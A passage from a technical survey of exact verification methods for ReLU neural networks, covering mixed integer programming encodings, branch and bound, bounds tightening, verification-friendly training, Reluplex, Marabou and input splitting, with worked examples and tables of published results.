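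A neuron must be either on or off, so a₁ = 0.75 is impossible, and the solver splits the problem into the cases a₁ = 1 and a₁ = 0. If a₁ = 1, then x is at least 0 and h₁ = x. The difference y = h₁ − h₂ then equals x for x up to 0.5 and stays at 0.5 for larger x, so its maximum is 0.5. If a₁ = 0, then x is at most 0 and h₁ = 0, so y = −h₂, which is at most 0.

| Case | Upper bound on y | What follows |
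|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.75 | above 0.6, so split on the first neuron |
| First neuron on (a₁ = 1) | 0.5 | below 0.6, so this case is settled |
| First neuron off (a₁ = 0) | 0 | below 0.6, so this case is settled |

Both cases are settled, which proves the property. The two neurons have four on/off patterns, but the proof took only three linear programs and never split on the second neuron. That neuron's output has a minus sign in front of it, so only the lower sides of its triangle affect the maximum, and those match the ReLU exactly.

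The constants matter even in this example. If every bound were replaced with M = 10, the top of the first triangle would be h₁ = (x + 10)/2, and the first relaxation would give a bound of 5.25, far worse than interval arithmetic. The split would still complete this proof. But this looser program would also need a split to prove the weaker property y ≤ 0.8, which the tight program proves without one.

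### Branch and bound in a commercial solver

A general solver such as Gurobi follows the same steps on a larger scale. Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming MIP A Primer on the Basics* describes the search as a tree whose root is the original program. Each split on a fractional binary variable adds two nodes, with the variable fixed at 0 in one and at 1 in the other.

The solver can prune (abandon) a node for any of three reasons. The node's relaxation may have no solution, in which case no input produces the node's combination of on and off neurons. The relaxation's solution may already give every integer variable a whole-number value, which leaves nothing to split. Or the node's bound may be no better than a solution the solver already has.

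That last rule depends on the incumbent, which is the best valid solution found so far. In a maximisation like the example, the incumbent's value is a lower limit on the answer, and the highest bound among the open nodes is an upper limit. The difference between these limits is called the gap, and the solver has found the exact maximum when the gap reaches zero.

Fischetti and Jo observe that good incumbents are easy to find in this program, unlike in many other mixed integer programs. Any input in the box determines every other variable, because one can run the network on it. In the example, the first relaxation gave x = 0.5, and running the network there gives a valid solution with y = 0.5. They therefore suggest finding a good input quickly by gradient descent and then letting the solver improve it. Choosing an on/off pattern at random is less reliable, since most patterns may match no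 input. The advantage disappears if the program includes the output conditions as constraints, because every valid solution is then a counterexample, which is what the solver is trying to find in the first place.

Before the search starts, the solver simplifies the program in a step called presolve, which removes variables whose values the constraints determine and tightens limits where it can. During the search, it adds cutting planes, which are inequalities that every whole-number solution satisfies but the current fractional solution does not. Gurobi calls cutting planes the most important source of progress in integer programming in recent years.

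In the example, y ≤ 0.5a₁ is a simple cutting plane. The constraints imply y ≤ a₁ and y ≤ 1.5 − a₁, which allow y = 0.75 when a₁ = 0.75. But a₁ must be 0 or 1. If it is 0, the first inequality gives y ≤ 0, and if it is 1, the second gives y ≤ 0.5, so y ≤ 0.5a₁ holds in both cases. Adding this inequality excludes the fractional solution, because it requires y ≤ 0.375 when a₁ = 0.75, and lowers the bound on y to 0.5 without any split.

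Solvers don't add every cut, because there are far too many and each one makes the linear programs slower to solve. The added computation has been an obstacle for neural networks. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) presents a way of deriving cuts from the branches a verifier has already explored, and reports that the method works on large networks that earlier cutting-plane methods could not handle.

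The choice of variable to split also affects the size of the tree. Cheng and colleagues have the solver split neurons in the early layers first, since these influence everything after them. When they combined this with tighter bounds, a query on a digit classifier that had run out of time after an hour took 66 seconds, but an easy query slowed from 0.5 to 328 seconds. They did not measure the two changes separately, so the branching order may have contributed little to either result.

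Different nodes can run on different processor cores. Cheng and colleagues found large gains up to 32 cores on a network with 200 hidden neurons and no further gain at 64.

A verifier can stop before it finds the exact maximum. In the example, it can stop once the upper bound falls to 0.6 or below, which proves the property, or once an incumbent exceeds 0.6, which disproves it. More generally, if the program minimises a margin, the verifier needs only the sign of the minimum.

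Gurobi's *Parameter Reference* lists a setting for each case. BestBdStop ends the run once the bound reaches a chosen value, which gives a proof, and BestObjStop ends it at the first solution at least as good as a chosen value, which gives a counterexample. Without a small tolerance on both values, rounding may keep the solver running after it has the answer. Gurobi's *Cutoff* page describes another option, which is to set the solver in advance to ignore solutions worse than a chosen value. If nothing better exists, the solver ends with a special status, which means UNSAT for a verifier.

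A solver can save most of the work by stopping as soon as it has proved or refuted the property. To prove y ≤ 0.8 in the example, it can stop after the first relaxation, which gives a bound of 0.75. To refute y ≤ 0.4, it only needs to run the network at x = 0.5. With default settings, it would continue in both cases until it had proved that the maximum is exactly 0.5.

### The first encodings

The basic technique came from outside machine learning. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) refers readers to optimization textbooks for it, and Fischetti and Jo say they cannot claim their model as new. Katz and colleagues had already tried a mixed integer encoding as a comparison for Reluplex. In *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, Lomuscio and Maganti (2017) gave a layer-by-layer encoding and a theorem that a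 set of outputs is reachable from a set of inputs exactly when the program has a solution. Over about eight months in 2017, five groups published versions that differ mainly in their constants and in what they compute.

| Encoding | Constants that loosen the inequalities | What the program computes |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | one M for each neuron, from interval arithmetic | the smallest change to any confidently classified input that makes the class doubtful |
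| Lomuscio and Maganti | one "sufficiently large" M | whether the network can produce an output in a given set |
| Dutta and colleagues | a very large M, or a quick estimate from the weights | the range of an output, to within a chosen tolerance |
| Tjeng and colleagues | separate l and u for each neuron | whether an image is robust, or the distance to its nearest adversarial example |
| Fischetti and Jo | two constants for each neuron, which smaller programs then tighten | the input that most excites a neuron, or a nearby adversarial example |

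The constants affect how tight the relaxation is. In the example, the second neuron's input ranges from −1.5 to 0.5. With separate lower and upper bounds, the relaxation lets the neuron's output reach 0.375 when the input is 0. A single M for the neuron has to cover the larger bound in magnitude, so M = 1.5 and the limit doubles to 0.75. With M = 1,000 for the whole network, the limit is 500. Cheng and colleagues computed an M for each neuron because, as they explained, a large M weakens the relaxation. They also use six inequalities instead of four, but the extra two follow from the others and do not tighten the relaxation.

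Fischetti and Jo write z = h − s, where h and s are both at least 0, and use the binary variable to make one of them zero. The solver turns this into h ≤ M⁺a and s ≤ M⁻(1 − a), where a = 1 again means on. Replacing s with h − z gives h ≤ z + M⁻(1 − a), so with M⁺ = u and M⁻ = −l this is the same encoding as that of Tjeng and colleagues. On a digit classifier with 70 hidden ReLUs, the solver found a provably optimal adversarial example within five minutes in 67% of runs when the constants were tightened beforehand, compared with 7% without tightening.

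The choice of what to compute can matter as much as the constants. Lomuscio and Maganti ask only whether their program has a solution. They used it on a small network that balances a pole on a moving cart. In less than a second the solver found a state, with the cart almost at the left end of its track, in which the network pushes the cart the wrong way. (To allow for rounding, they let each layer's equations be off by a tiny amount, and the solver minimises the total of these errors.)

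Cheng and colleagues seek a bound that applies much more broadly, to every input that the network assigns to a class with enough confidence. Both the original input and the changed one are therefore unknown, and the program has to describe the network's behaviour on each. Computing the bound took under two seconds for a network with 15 hidden neurons, and 37 minutes with 360 parallel processes for one with 70 hidden neurons and 60 inputs.

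Sherlock, a tool by Dutta and colleagues, combines local search with mixed integer programming. It starts from a random input and follows the gradient until y stops increasing, at some value u. It then uses a mixed integer program to check whether any input gives at least u + δ, where δ is the tolerance. If one does, Sherlock restarts the local search from that input. Otherwise, u + δ is an upper bound on y within δ of the true maximum. On the two-neuron network, a local search from x = 0.2 reaches y = 0.5, and with δ = 0.001 a single query proves that y stays below 0.501.

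Several of these papers compare their methods with Reluplex by counting neurons, which is a poor guide. Lomuscio and Maganti say that their method copes easily with more than 500 ReLUs, while Katz and colleagues had tested up to 300. But Lomuscio and Maganti's example of that size is a text classifier with one hidden layer. They fixed all but 50 of its 1,000 inputs and searched for an output that they already knew to be possible. Sherlock found the range of a trained network with 1,500 neurons and two inputs in under ten minutes, but could not do so within 20 minutes for any of 100 random networks with only 250 neurons and ten inputs, even though half of their connections were missing.

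## Tighter bounds and stronger formulations

Solving time depends heavily on how tight the bounds l and u on each ReLU's input are. In the two-neuron network y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5), loosening the bounds to −10 and 10 raised the relaxation's upper limit on y from 0.75 to 5.25.

Tight bounds also remove binary variables. If x ranged only from 0 to 1, the first neuron would always be on, and the relaxation would give the exact maximum of 0.5 without a split. Each neuron fixed this way halves the number of on/off patterns the solver might have to check.

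### From intervals to integer programs

Interval arithmetic is the fastest way to get bounds. To find the upper limit of a weighted sum, it takes each input's upper limit where the weight is positive and its lower limit where the weight is negative. The width of the resulting interval is

u − l = Σ |wⱼ| × (width of input j).

If 50 inputs have equally wide intervals, a neuron that adds them up with weights of 0.1 or −0.1 has an interval five times as wide as each input's. ReLUs cut off the negative part of each interval, but the widths still multiply from layer to layer. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (Sosnin and Tsay, 2024) cites work by Badilla and colleagues to support the point that these bounds weaken exponentially with depth.

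A slower method solves two linear programs for each neuron, one to maximise its input z and one to minimise it, subject to the relaxed constraints of all the earlier layers. This accounts for some of the dependencies between neurons. The slowest method keeps the binary variables in those programs. It finds the exact range of z, but doing so for a neuron near the output can be almost as hard as solving the original problem.

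Suppose the two-neuron network feeds another ReLU whose input is y − c for some constant c. This ReLU is guaranteed to be off for every allowed input if the upper bound on y − c is at or below zero. With the earlier upper bounds on y, that requires c to be at least 1 for interval arithmetic, 0.75 for the linear program and 0.5 for the integer program.

| Input to the new neuron | Upper limit, intervals | Upper limit, linear program | Upper limit, integer program | Result |
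|---|---|---|---|---|
| y − 1.2 | −0.2 | not needed | not needed | off |
| y − 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.05 | not needed | off |
| y − 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.15 | −0.1 | off |
| y − 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.1 | unstable |

The "not needed" entries are the idea behind progressive bounds tightening, which Tjeng and colleagues introduced. For each neuron, the procedure is as follows:

1. Compute an upper bound by the fastest method. If it is at or below zero, the neuron is off, so stop.
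2. Compute a lower bound by the same method. If it is at or above zero, the neuron is on, so stop.
3. Otherwise repeat both steps with the next slower method, and keep the best bounds found so far.
4. If the slowest method also fails to settle the neuron, give it a binary variable and use the best bounds as its constants.

Stopping early does not weaken the encoding, because once a neuron is known to be off, its output is zero whether the upper bound on its input is −0.2 or −0.7. First-layer neurons need only interval arithmetic, which is exact there because the network's inputs vary independently.

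Tjeng and colleagues describe the integer program for each neuron but go no further than linear programs in their experiments. They also correct a claim by Cheng and colleagues that such a program is useless unless it runs to completion, since the verifier can stop the solver at any time and use its current upper bound on z as u.

### Results on image classifiers

Tjeng and colleagues tested the method on classifiers for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and an attacker may change each one by up to ε. The adversarial error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies under at least one permitted change. The solver had 1,200 seconds per image on eight processor cores. The table gives a range where the solver ran out of time on some images.

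| Network | Training | ε | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Mean time (s) | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small convolutional | certified | 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 | 4.38% |
| Digits, small convolutional | adversarial | 0.1 | 4,804 | 546 | 136 | 4.21–7.21% |
| Digits, large convolutional | certified | 0.1 | 48,064 | 312 | 46 | 2.73–2.74% |
| Digits, two hidden layers | adversarial | 0.1 | 400 | 55 | 3.7 | 9.74% |
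| Digits, one hidden layer | certified, by another method | 0.1 | 500 | 298 | 312 | 14.36–30.81% |
| Photographs, residual | certified | 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 | 77.29–77.60% |

Adversarial training trains a network on examples produced by attacks, while certified training minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. Of two versions of the small convolutional network with the same architecture, the one with certified training was almost 40 times faster to verify. The network that took the longest to verify had only 500 ReLUs.

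The number of unstable neurons predicts difficulty better than the total number of neurons, but not perfectly. The residual network has the largest number of them, yet its mean time was only 15 seconds. Difficulty also depends on how many of the nine wrong labels the bounds rule out before the search begins. The bounds ruled out about seven on average for the residual network and none for the slow network with one hidden layer.

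For the small network with certified training, the solver verified more than 95% of the images without branching. Checking all 10,000 test images took about ten hours and gave the first exact adversarial error for a digit classifier at ε = 0.1. On a version trained for ε = 0.4, a standard gradient attack underestimated the adversarial error, giving 39.22% when the exact value was 48.98%.

This was the first complete verifier to handle a network with more than 100,000 ReLUs, but that residual network misclassified 72.93% of the unaltered test images. Fewer than 2% of its neurons were unstable, partly because ε was small. An ACAS Xu property such as property 7, which allows any angles, covers a much larger share of the input range and probably leaves far more neurons unstable.

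Tjeng and colleagues also removed one feature of their method at a time, using the small digit network with certified training.

| Version | Computing bounds (s) | Solving (s) | Mean nodes searched | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.44 | 0.08 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Linear programs from the start | 7.66 | 0.11 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Bounds valid for every possible image | 1.49 | 56.47 | 650 | 0.47% |
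| One constant M per neuron in place of l and u | 4,465 | 133 | 1,279 | 3% |

(The third row excludes 3,593 seconds spent once on computing bounds that hold for all images.) Trying interval arithmetic first roughly halved the time spent on bounds. Restricting the bounds to the neighbourhood of the image under test helped much more, because bounds that hold for every image leave many neurons unstable that are stable near any particular image. Using a single constant M caused the largest slowdown. It slowed the bounding step as well as the final search, because the linear programs that compute the bounds contain the same inequalities.

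The method found the nearest adversarial example on small digit classifiers 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, though the comparison is rough because the Reluplex times came from another group's paper. Replacing Gurobi with an open-source solver raised the mean time on the small network from 3.5 seconds to 19 seconds with Cbc and 36 seconds with GLPK.

### Inequalities over the individual inputs

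Even with perfect bounds, the triangle relaxation is looser than it has to be, because it uses only the weighted sum z and ignores which inputs produced it. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, show what this costs with a neuron that has two inputs between 0 and 1:

h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5).

Here l = −1.5 and u = 0.5. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the sum is −0.5 and the true output is 0, but the triangle allows h to reach 0.25. The inequality h ≤ 0.5x₂ excludes that value. It is valid over the whole input square if it holds at the four corners, because a ReLU of a weighted sum is convex, and a linear function that is at least as large as a convex function at every corner is at least as large everywhere in the square. The output is 0.5 at (1, 1), where 0.5x₂ is also 0.5, and 0 at the other three corners, where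 0.5x₂ is at least 0.

The triangle relaxation's error grows with the number of inputs. For example, a ReLU neuron might sum 100 inputs that each range from −1 to 1. When half the inputs are 1 and half are −1, the sum and the true output are both 0, but the triangle relaxation allows outputs as high as 50. The tightest possible convex relaxation allows only 0, because this point is a corner of the input box.

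One way to get that relaxation is to give each neuron its own copy of its inputs, split into a part for the "on" case and a part for the "off" case. This formulation is ideal, which means that the binary variable is a whole number at every corner of the relaxed region, so a linear program over a single neuron would need no branching. However, with these copies, the inputs and hidden layers of an ACAS Xu network would need 13,055 continuous variables instead of 305, by the formula that Anderson and colleagues give. They also say that such formulations have a reputation among specialists for running slower than their tightness would suggest.

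Their main result is an ideal formulation without the copies. Let a be the usual binary variable, and let Lᵢ and Uᵢ be the ends of input i's range that make wᵢxᵢ smallest and largest. For every subset I of the inputs, the formulation has one inequality:

h ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ(1 − a)) + (b + Σ′ wᵢUᵢ)a

The first sum runs over the inputs in I and the second, marked with a prime, over the rest. If I contains every input, this is the familiar h ≤ z − l(1 − a), and if I is empty, it is h ≤ u·a. The standard encoding therefore uses two of these inequalities and omits all the others. In the example there are four:

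- h ≤ 0.5a
- h ≤ x₁ − 0.5a
- h ≤ x₂ − 0.5a
- h ≤ x₁ + x₂ − 1.5a

Adding the first to the third gives 2h ≤ x₂, which is the inequality that excluded the false value.

A neuron's n inputs have 2ⁿ subsets. That is 32 for a first-layer neuron in an ACAS Xu network and 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, for a neuron in any later hidden layer. Anderson and colleagues prove that, apart from degenerate cases, none of the inequalities is redundant, so no shorter list in the same variables can describe the same set.

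A solver needs only the few inequalities that its current solution violates, and it can find the most violated one quickly. For given fractional values of x, h and a, each input contributes wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ(1 − a)) to the right-hand side if it is in I, and wᵢUᵢa otherwise. The contributions don't affect one another, so the solver can pick the smaller one for each input, which takes n comparisons instead of a search through 2ⁿ subsets.

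In the example, suppose the relaxation returns x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, h = 0.25 and a = 0.5. The first input contributes 1 if it is in I and 0.5 if it is not, so it is left out. The second contributes 0 if it is in I and 0.5 if it is not, so it is included. With the bias term ba = −0.75, the right-hand side is 0.5 + 0 − 0.75 = −0.25. This is less than h, so the solution violates the inequality. The solver adds the inequality to the program, solves the relaxation again and repeats the check. Anderson and colleagues report that a few rounds can cut Gurobi's solving time on digit classifiers by orders of magnitude.

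The formulation is ideal for each neuron separately, but combining these formulations for a whole network generally does not give an ideal one. In the earlier two-neuron network, for example, each neuron has the single input x, so the triangle is already the best possible for each, and the new inequalities would leave the limit at 0.75. That limit is loose because the two neurons share an input.

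### Grouping the inputs

In 2021 Tsay, Kronqvist and colleagues proposed a compromise between the standard encoding and the formulation that copies every input (summarised by Sosnin and Tsay). They divide a neuron's inputs into P groups, introduce one variable for the weighted sum of each group, and apply the formulation with copies to those P sums. A neuron with 50 inputs and P = 2 therefore needs copies of two sums instead of 50 inputs. Setting P = 1 gives the triangle relaxation, and using one group per input gives a relaxation as tight as the ideal formulation.

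The choice of groups affects how tight the relaxation is. For example, if a neuron sums four inputs that each range from −1 to 1, and their values are 1, −1, 1 and −1, the true output is 0 but the triangle relaxation allows 2. Grouping the first input with the third and the second with the fourth gives partial sums of 2 and −2, which are at the ends of their ranges, so the relaxation is exact at this point. Grouping the first with the second and the third with the fourth makes both partial sums 0, and the relaxation still allows 2.

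### What tightening costs and saves

Sosnin and Tsay measured the trade-off on small networks that control a simulated physical system. Each network imitates a controller that repeatedly solves an optimization problem to choose its next action. They trained 100 networks with six layers of ten neurons and 100 with a single layer of 60, then asked how far the system's state could move in a given direction over four time steps. Answering this requires four linked copies of the network in one program, so the six-layer networks become very deep. For these, the results were:

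| Method for the bounds | Time for bounds (s) | Solving time (s) | Solved within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.03 | 996 | 76 of 100 |
| Linear or integer programs over one layer at a time | 1.65 | 809 | 76 |
| Linear programs, standard encoding | 9.4 | 423 | 86 |
| Linear programs, two groups | 38 | 345 | 86 |
| Linear programs, four groups | 85 | 272 | 96 |
| Integer programs | 1,126 | 5.7 | 100 |

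The solving times are averages over the problems that every method solved, which makes interval arithmetic look better than it was. For a single direction, linear programs with four groups had the lowest total time, at 357 seconds. Integer programs took over 1,100 seconds, nearly all of it spent computing the bounds. But the bounds don't depend on the direction, so they can be reused, and an engineer who wants the shape of the reachable region has to check many directions. On these averages, the exact bounds from integer programs give the lowest total time for four or more directions.

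A good controller brings the system back to its target, so the range of possible states should shrink at every step. In a test over three time steps, only the exact bounds from the integer programs shrank. The bounds from all other methods grew exponentially, with interval arithmetic's growing much faster than the rest. Linear bound propagation with optimised slopes, intended as a fast alternative to linear programs, took 65 seconds on the deep networks and gave looser bounds than the standard linear programs produced in nine seconds.

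Tightening the bounds helped less on the single-layer networks, where the total time was 63 seconds with interval arithmetic, 47 with standard linear programs and 439 with integer programs. It also helped less in finding the largest difference between a six-layer network and the controller it imitates. Exact bounds took 5.5 seconds to compute but reduced the solving time only from 1,238 to 885 seconds. Sosnin and Tsay think most of the difficulty there comes from encoding the original controller, which tighter bounds on the network do not affect.

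### Training for easier verification

Tighter bounds and stronger formulations leave the network unchanged, but changing it can save more time. In the network that was slowest to verify, which had 500 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of first-layer weights and 25% of output weights to zero. The mean verification time fell from 312 to 70 seconds, while the error on unaltered images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. Removing 90% of the first-layer weights cut the time to 22 seconds, but raised that error to 4.93% and the proven minimum adversarial error from 14.36% to 17.97%.

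They also suggested training networks to have more stable neurons. Xiao and colleagues did this by adding a penalty to the training loss for each neuron:

−tanh(1 + u·l)

The penalty is close to its minimum of −1 when l and u have the same sign, because their product is then positive, and it rises towards 1 when they have opposite signs and the neuron is therefore unstable. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, reports that the penalty reduced the number of unstable neurons and considerably sped up verification by mixed integer programming.

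Tsay devised and tested three penalties for networks that replace a complicated function inside an optimization problem. The first is the average width u − l of the neurons' intervals. The second is the average distance to stability, which for an unstable neuron is the smaller of −l and u. The third is the gap between the network's true output and the value the relaxation allows, measured at training points.

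He trained networks to imitate standard test functions and used Gurobi to find the exact minimum of each network's output, with a time limit of 1,800 seconds. The times and neuron counts below are for networks with five hidden layers of 25 neurons each, trained on a two-input version of the Ackley function, which has many local minima. The error column gives the test error relative to ordinary training, averaged over three functions.

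| Penalty | Weight | Unstable, of 125 | Solving time (s) | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 125 | over 1,800 | 1.00 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 0.0001 | 124.5 | over 1,800 | 1.01 |
| Distance to stability | 0.0001 | 101 | 492 | 0.80 |
| Interval width | 0.0001 | 99 | 470 | 0.78 |
| Relaxation gap | 0.0001 | 125 | 592 | 0.90 |
| Width and gap | 0.0001 | 100 | 2.5 | 0.89 |
| Interval width | 0.001 | 67 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
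| Width and gap | 0.001 | 64 | 0.2 | 3.75 |

At the lower weight, Tsay's penalties reduced both the error and the solving time. The gap penalty made the relaxation almost perfectly tight but stabilised no neurons, while the width penalty stabilised some but left a larger gap. Solving was about 200 times faster with both penalties than with either alone. At the higher weight, the networks were even easier to solve, but the error with the combined penalty was nearly four times as large.

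Xiao and colleagues' penalty had almost no effect here, which Tsay attributes to a weak gradient. The penalty's slope when u·l is −5 is about 1/750 of its slope at −1, which suggests that it hardly affects neurons with wide bounds during training. Xiao and colleagues trained classifiers against small perturbations, where bounds are much narrower, so Tsay's result does not contradict theirs.

In a more practical test, networks predicted the costs of serving customers from different sets of facilities, and the solver chose which of 50 facilities to open. A width penalty of weight 0.01 cut the solving time for the deepest networks from 702 seconds to 0.19 seconds. It also reduced the number of unstable neurons from 125 to 19 and made the predictions slightly more accurate. An ordinary penalty on the size of the weights, at the same setting, also cut the solving time for the smaller networks,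 to 0.03 seconds. But those networks had ten times the prediction error, because they had become nearly constant functions, which are trivial to optimise.

Training took 1.4 to 3 times as long with the width or stability penalty and 4 to 11 times as long with the gap penalty, which requires solving linear programs throughout training. These experiments measured optimization over a whole input box. In verification, the solver can often stop before it finds the exact minimum, so the speed-ups may be different.

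The benefit can also be limited to the region that the training targeted. Tjeng and colleagues tested a digit classifier with certified training for ε = 0.1, and its number of unstable neurons rose sharply once ε passed 0.102. Training penalties also can't help with networks whose weights are already final, such as the 45 ACAS Xu networks, because retraining would produce different networks.

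## Exact search built for ReLU networks

A general mixed integer programming (MIP) solver does not represent the fact that a binary variable, a weighted sum and an output belong to the same neuron, or that the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network determine the state of all 300 ReLUs. Since 2017, researchers have built exact methods that use this structure. These methods differ in what they split into cases and how they bound each case.

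### Reluplex

Reluplex extends the simplex method for linear programs. Katz and colleagues give each ReLU one variable for its input, the weighted sum z, and another for its output h. The weighted sums become linear equations, but the rule h = max(0, z) stays outside the linear program. The solver allows z and h to violate this rule during the search and corrects their values later.

The simplex method starts from values that may lie outside some variables' limits and repairs them step by step. It can change some variables freely, which is called an update, and it computes the others from the equations. If a computed variable is outside its limits, the solver swaps its role with that of a free variable that has room to move. This swap is called a pivot, and the solver then updates the newly freed variable. Reluplex adds similar steps for a ReLU whose variables z and h are inconsistent, and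 can change either one to match the other.

Katz and colleagues' example uses the absolute-value network from earlier, y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and the query is whether any x from 0 to 1 gives a y from 0.5 to 1. The solver starts with every variable at zero.

| Step | x | z₁ | h₁ | z₂ | h₂ | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
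| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y should equal h₁ + h₂ |
| Raise h₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | h₁ should equal max(0, z₁) |
| Raise z₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | z₁ should equal x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | z₂ should equal −x |
| Lower z₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

The solver has found x = 0.5 without splitting on either ReLU. It could have looped if it had raised h₂ instead of h₁. It would next have raised z₂ to 0.5, which requires x = −0.5. Moving x back to 0 would then return z₂ to 0 and violate the same ReLU again. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits on it when the count reaches five, which also guarantees that the search ends. Katz and colleagues chose this limit by experiment.

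Repairs can find a counterexample, but they can't show that none exists. Suppose x ranges from −1 to 1 and the property is that y stays below 1.5. The linear equations alone allow h₁ = h₂ = 0.75, so the solver could keep making repairs forever. Splitting on the first ReLU proves the property, because y is at most 1 in both cases.

The triangle relaxation would have proved this property without a split. Its upper bounds on the two outputs are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which always sum to 1. Reluplex does not link z and h this way before a split, so its relaxation is looser than the one in a well-built MIP.

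Reluplex partly compensates by tightening bounds throughout the search. After every pivot, it applies interval arithmetic to the current equations, which can give better bounds than the original ones. In the worked example, z₂ = −x and x is at least 0, so the second ReLU must be off. On the aircraft networks, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to determine whether each of the others was on or off. The maximum depth of nested splits averaged 21 to 69, depending on the property.

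When the bounds contradict each other, the solver can sometimes undo several splits at once. Katz and colleagues give an example in which the solver is eight splits deep when it finds a contradiction that split 5 had already caused. It then undoes splits 6, 7 and 8 without trying their other cases.

The difficulty of this kind of search depends on a network's shape as well as its size. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018), whose authors include four of Reluplex's five, reported that networks with many narrow layers were generally easier for the solver than networks with a few wide ones. The paper described these experiments as initial and gave no figures.

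Reluplex finished all eight simple queries and Gurobi finished three, but the comparison favoured Reluplex in two ways. All eight queries had a solution, and repairs work well in that case. Gurobi's encoding also used a "very large" constant M for every ReLU, which makes the relaxation almost useless. Gurobi's logs fit this explanation, because it was quick whenever it needed no case split and timed out whenever it did. Tjeng and colleagues' MIP, with separate tight bounds for each neuron, was later far faster than Reluplex on small digit classifiers. Reluplex is therefore most likely to be faster than MIP when a counterexample exists and a few repairs can reach it.

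### Marabou

Marabou began in 2019 as a new implementation of Reluplex with its own linear programming engine. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that has since replaced most of its original method.

One change in Marabou 2.0 is how the solver carries out a split. In Reluplex, the "on" case needs the equation h = z, and adding an equation forces the simplex engine to rebuild its tables. Marabou 2.0 defines s = h − z at the outset and requires both s and h to be at least 0. The "on" case is then s ≤ 0 and the "off" case is h ≤ 0, so a split only changes one variable's upper bound. Wu and colleagues found that this cut the simplex engine's running time by more than 50%.

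Another change is a procedure called DeepSoI, which tries to reduce the total error over all the ReLUs instead of repairing them one at a time. The error for a single ReLU is the smaller of h and s, which is zero exactly when h = max(0, z). DeepSoI minimises the total by a partly random search within a convex relaxation of the network. If the total reaches zero, the solver has found a counterexample. Otherwise, it splits on the ReLU that it estimates affects the total most.

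Marabou 2.0 also recomputes every neuron's bounds after each split by passing linear functions through the layers, and the tighter bounds may fix more ReLUs. The bounds in each case are therefore much tighter than in Reluplex. On 745 queries from four applications, Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast as an early version of Marabou on 428 and at least ten times as fast on 263. Its median peak memory was 57 MB, compared with 604 MB for the early version.

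The tool can optionally compute the bounds and then pass the whole problem to Gurobi as a MIP. Wu and colleagues included this mode because Gurobi and the tool's own solver each do well on some problems where the other does badly. In another mode, several processors work on the same query with different random seeds, which helps because DeepSoI's search is partly random.

*Conv-Reluplex* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2021) tries to extend Reluplex to image classifiers, but it verifies only the layers after convolution and pooling, which is much less than its title suggests. The method runs an image through the convolutional and pooling layers of a digit classifier and stores the resulting features. It then uses Reluplex to check the remaining layers for every set of features within δ of the stored ones. For one image of a 6, it found no misclassification at δ = 0.2, but at δ = 0.3 it found a set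 of features that the network classified as a 5.

The result at δ = 0.2 applies to changes in features and proves nothing about changes to the image. A small change to the pixels can move a feature by more than 0.2, and many feature values within that distance may not correspond to any image. When Reluplex finds a counterexample, the framework works backwards to an image, but it only requires each pixel to lie between 0 and 1, so the image may be far from the original.

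The published rule for working backward through a max-pooling layer, which keeps the largest value in each small window, is also flawed because it lowers values that are too large but never raises any. If the counterexample needs a larger maximum than the original features had, the reconstructed features will not produce it. The method still generates images that fool the classifier, and training on some of them raised its accuracy on others from 0% to 99.65%. But verification does not require working backward through a convolution, which is linear and fits directly into an exact encoding.

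### Cutting up the input box

Input splitting divides the region of inputs rather than branching on individual neurons. The verifier computes upper and lower bounds on the output over the whole input box. If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, it halves one input's range and repeats the calculation on each half. It drops a box once the bounds prove the property there, and stops with a counterexample if a tested point violates it. This works because the output can't change much within a very small box, so the error in the bounds shrinks with the box.

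ReluVal, which *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) introduced, combines this procedure with better interval arithmetic and needs no SMT solver. Ordinary intervals lose track of where a number came from. If x lies between 0 and 1, they give x − x a range from −1 to 1. A symbolic interval instead stores two linear functions of the network's inputs:

l₀ + Σ lᵢxᵢ ≤ z ≤ u₀ + Σ uᵢxᵢ

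To bound a weighted sum from above, the verifier uses the upper function of each term with a positive weight and the lower function of each term with a negative weight. If an input appears in several terms, its coefficients are added and may cancel. A ReLU that is on throughout the box leaves both functions unchanged, and one that is off throughout replaces them with zero. The error comes from unstable ReLUs. The simplest way to handle one is to replace its output with the constant range from 0 to its upper bound.

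The network from the MIP example, y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5), illustrates the method. As before, x ranges from −1 to 1 and the property is y ≤ 0.6.

| Range of x | First neuron | Second neuron | Upper bound on y | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | unstable | unstable | 1 | halve |
| −1 to 0 | off | off | 0 | drop |
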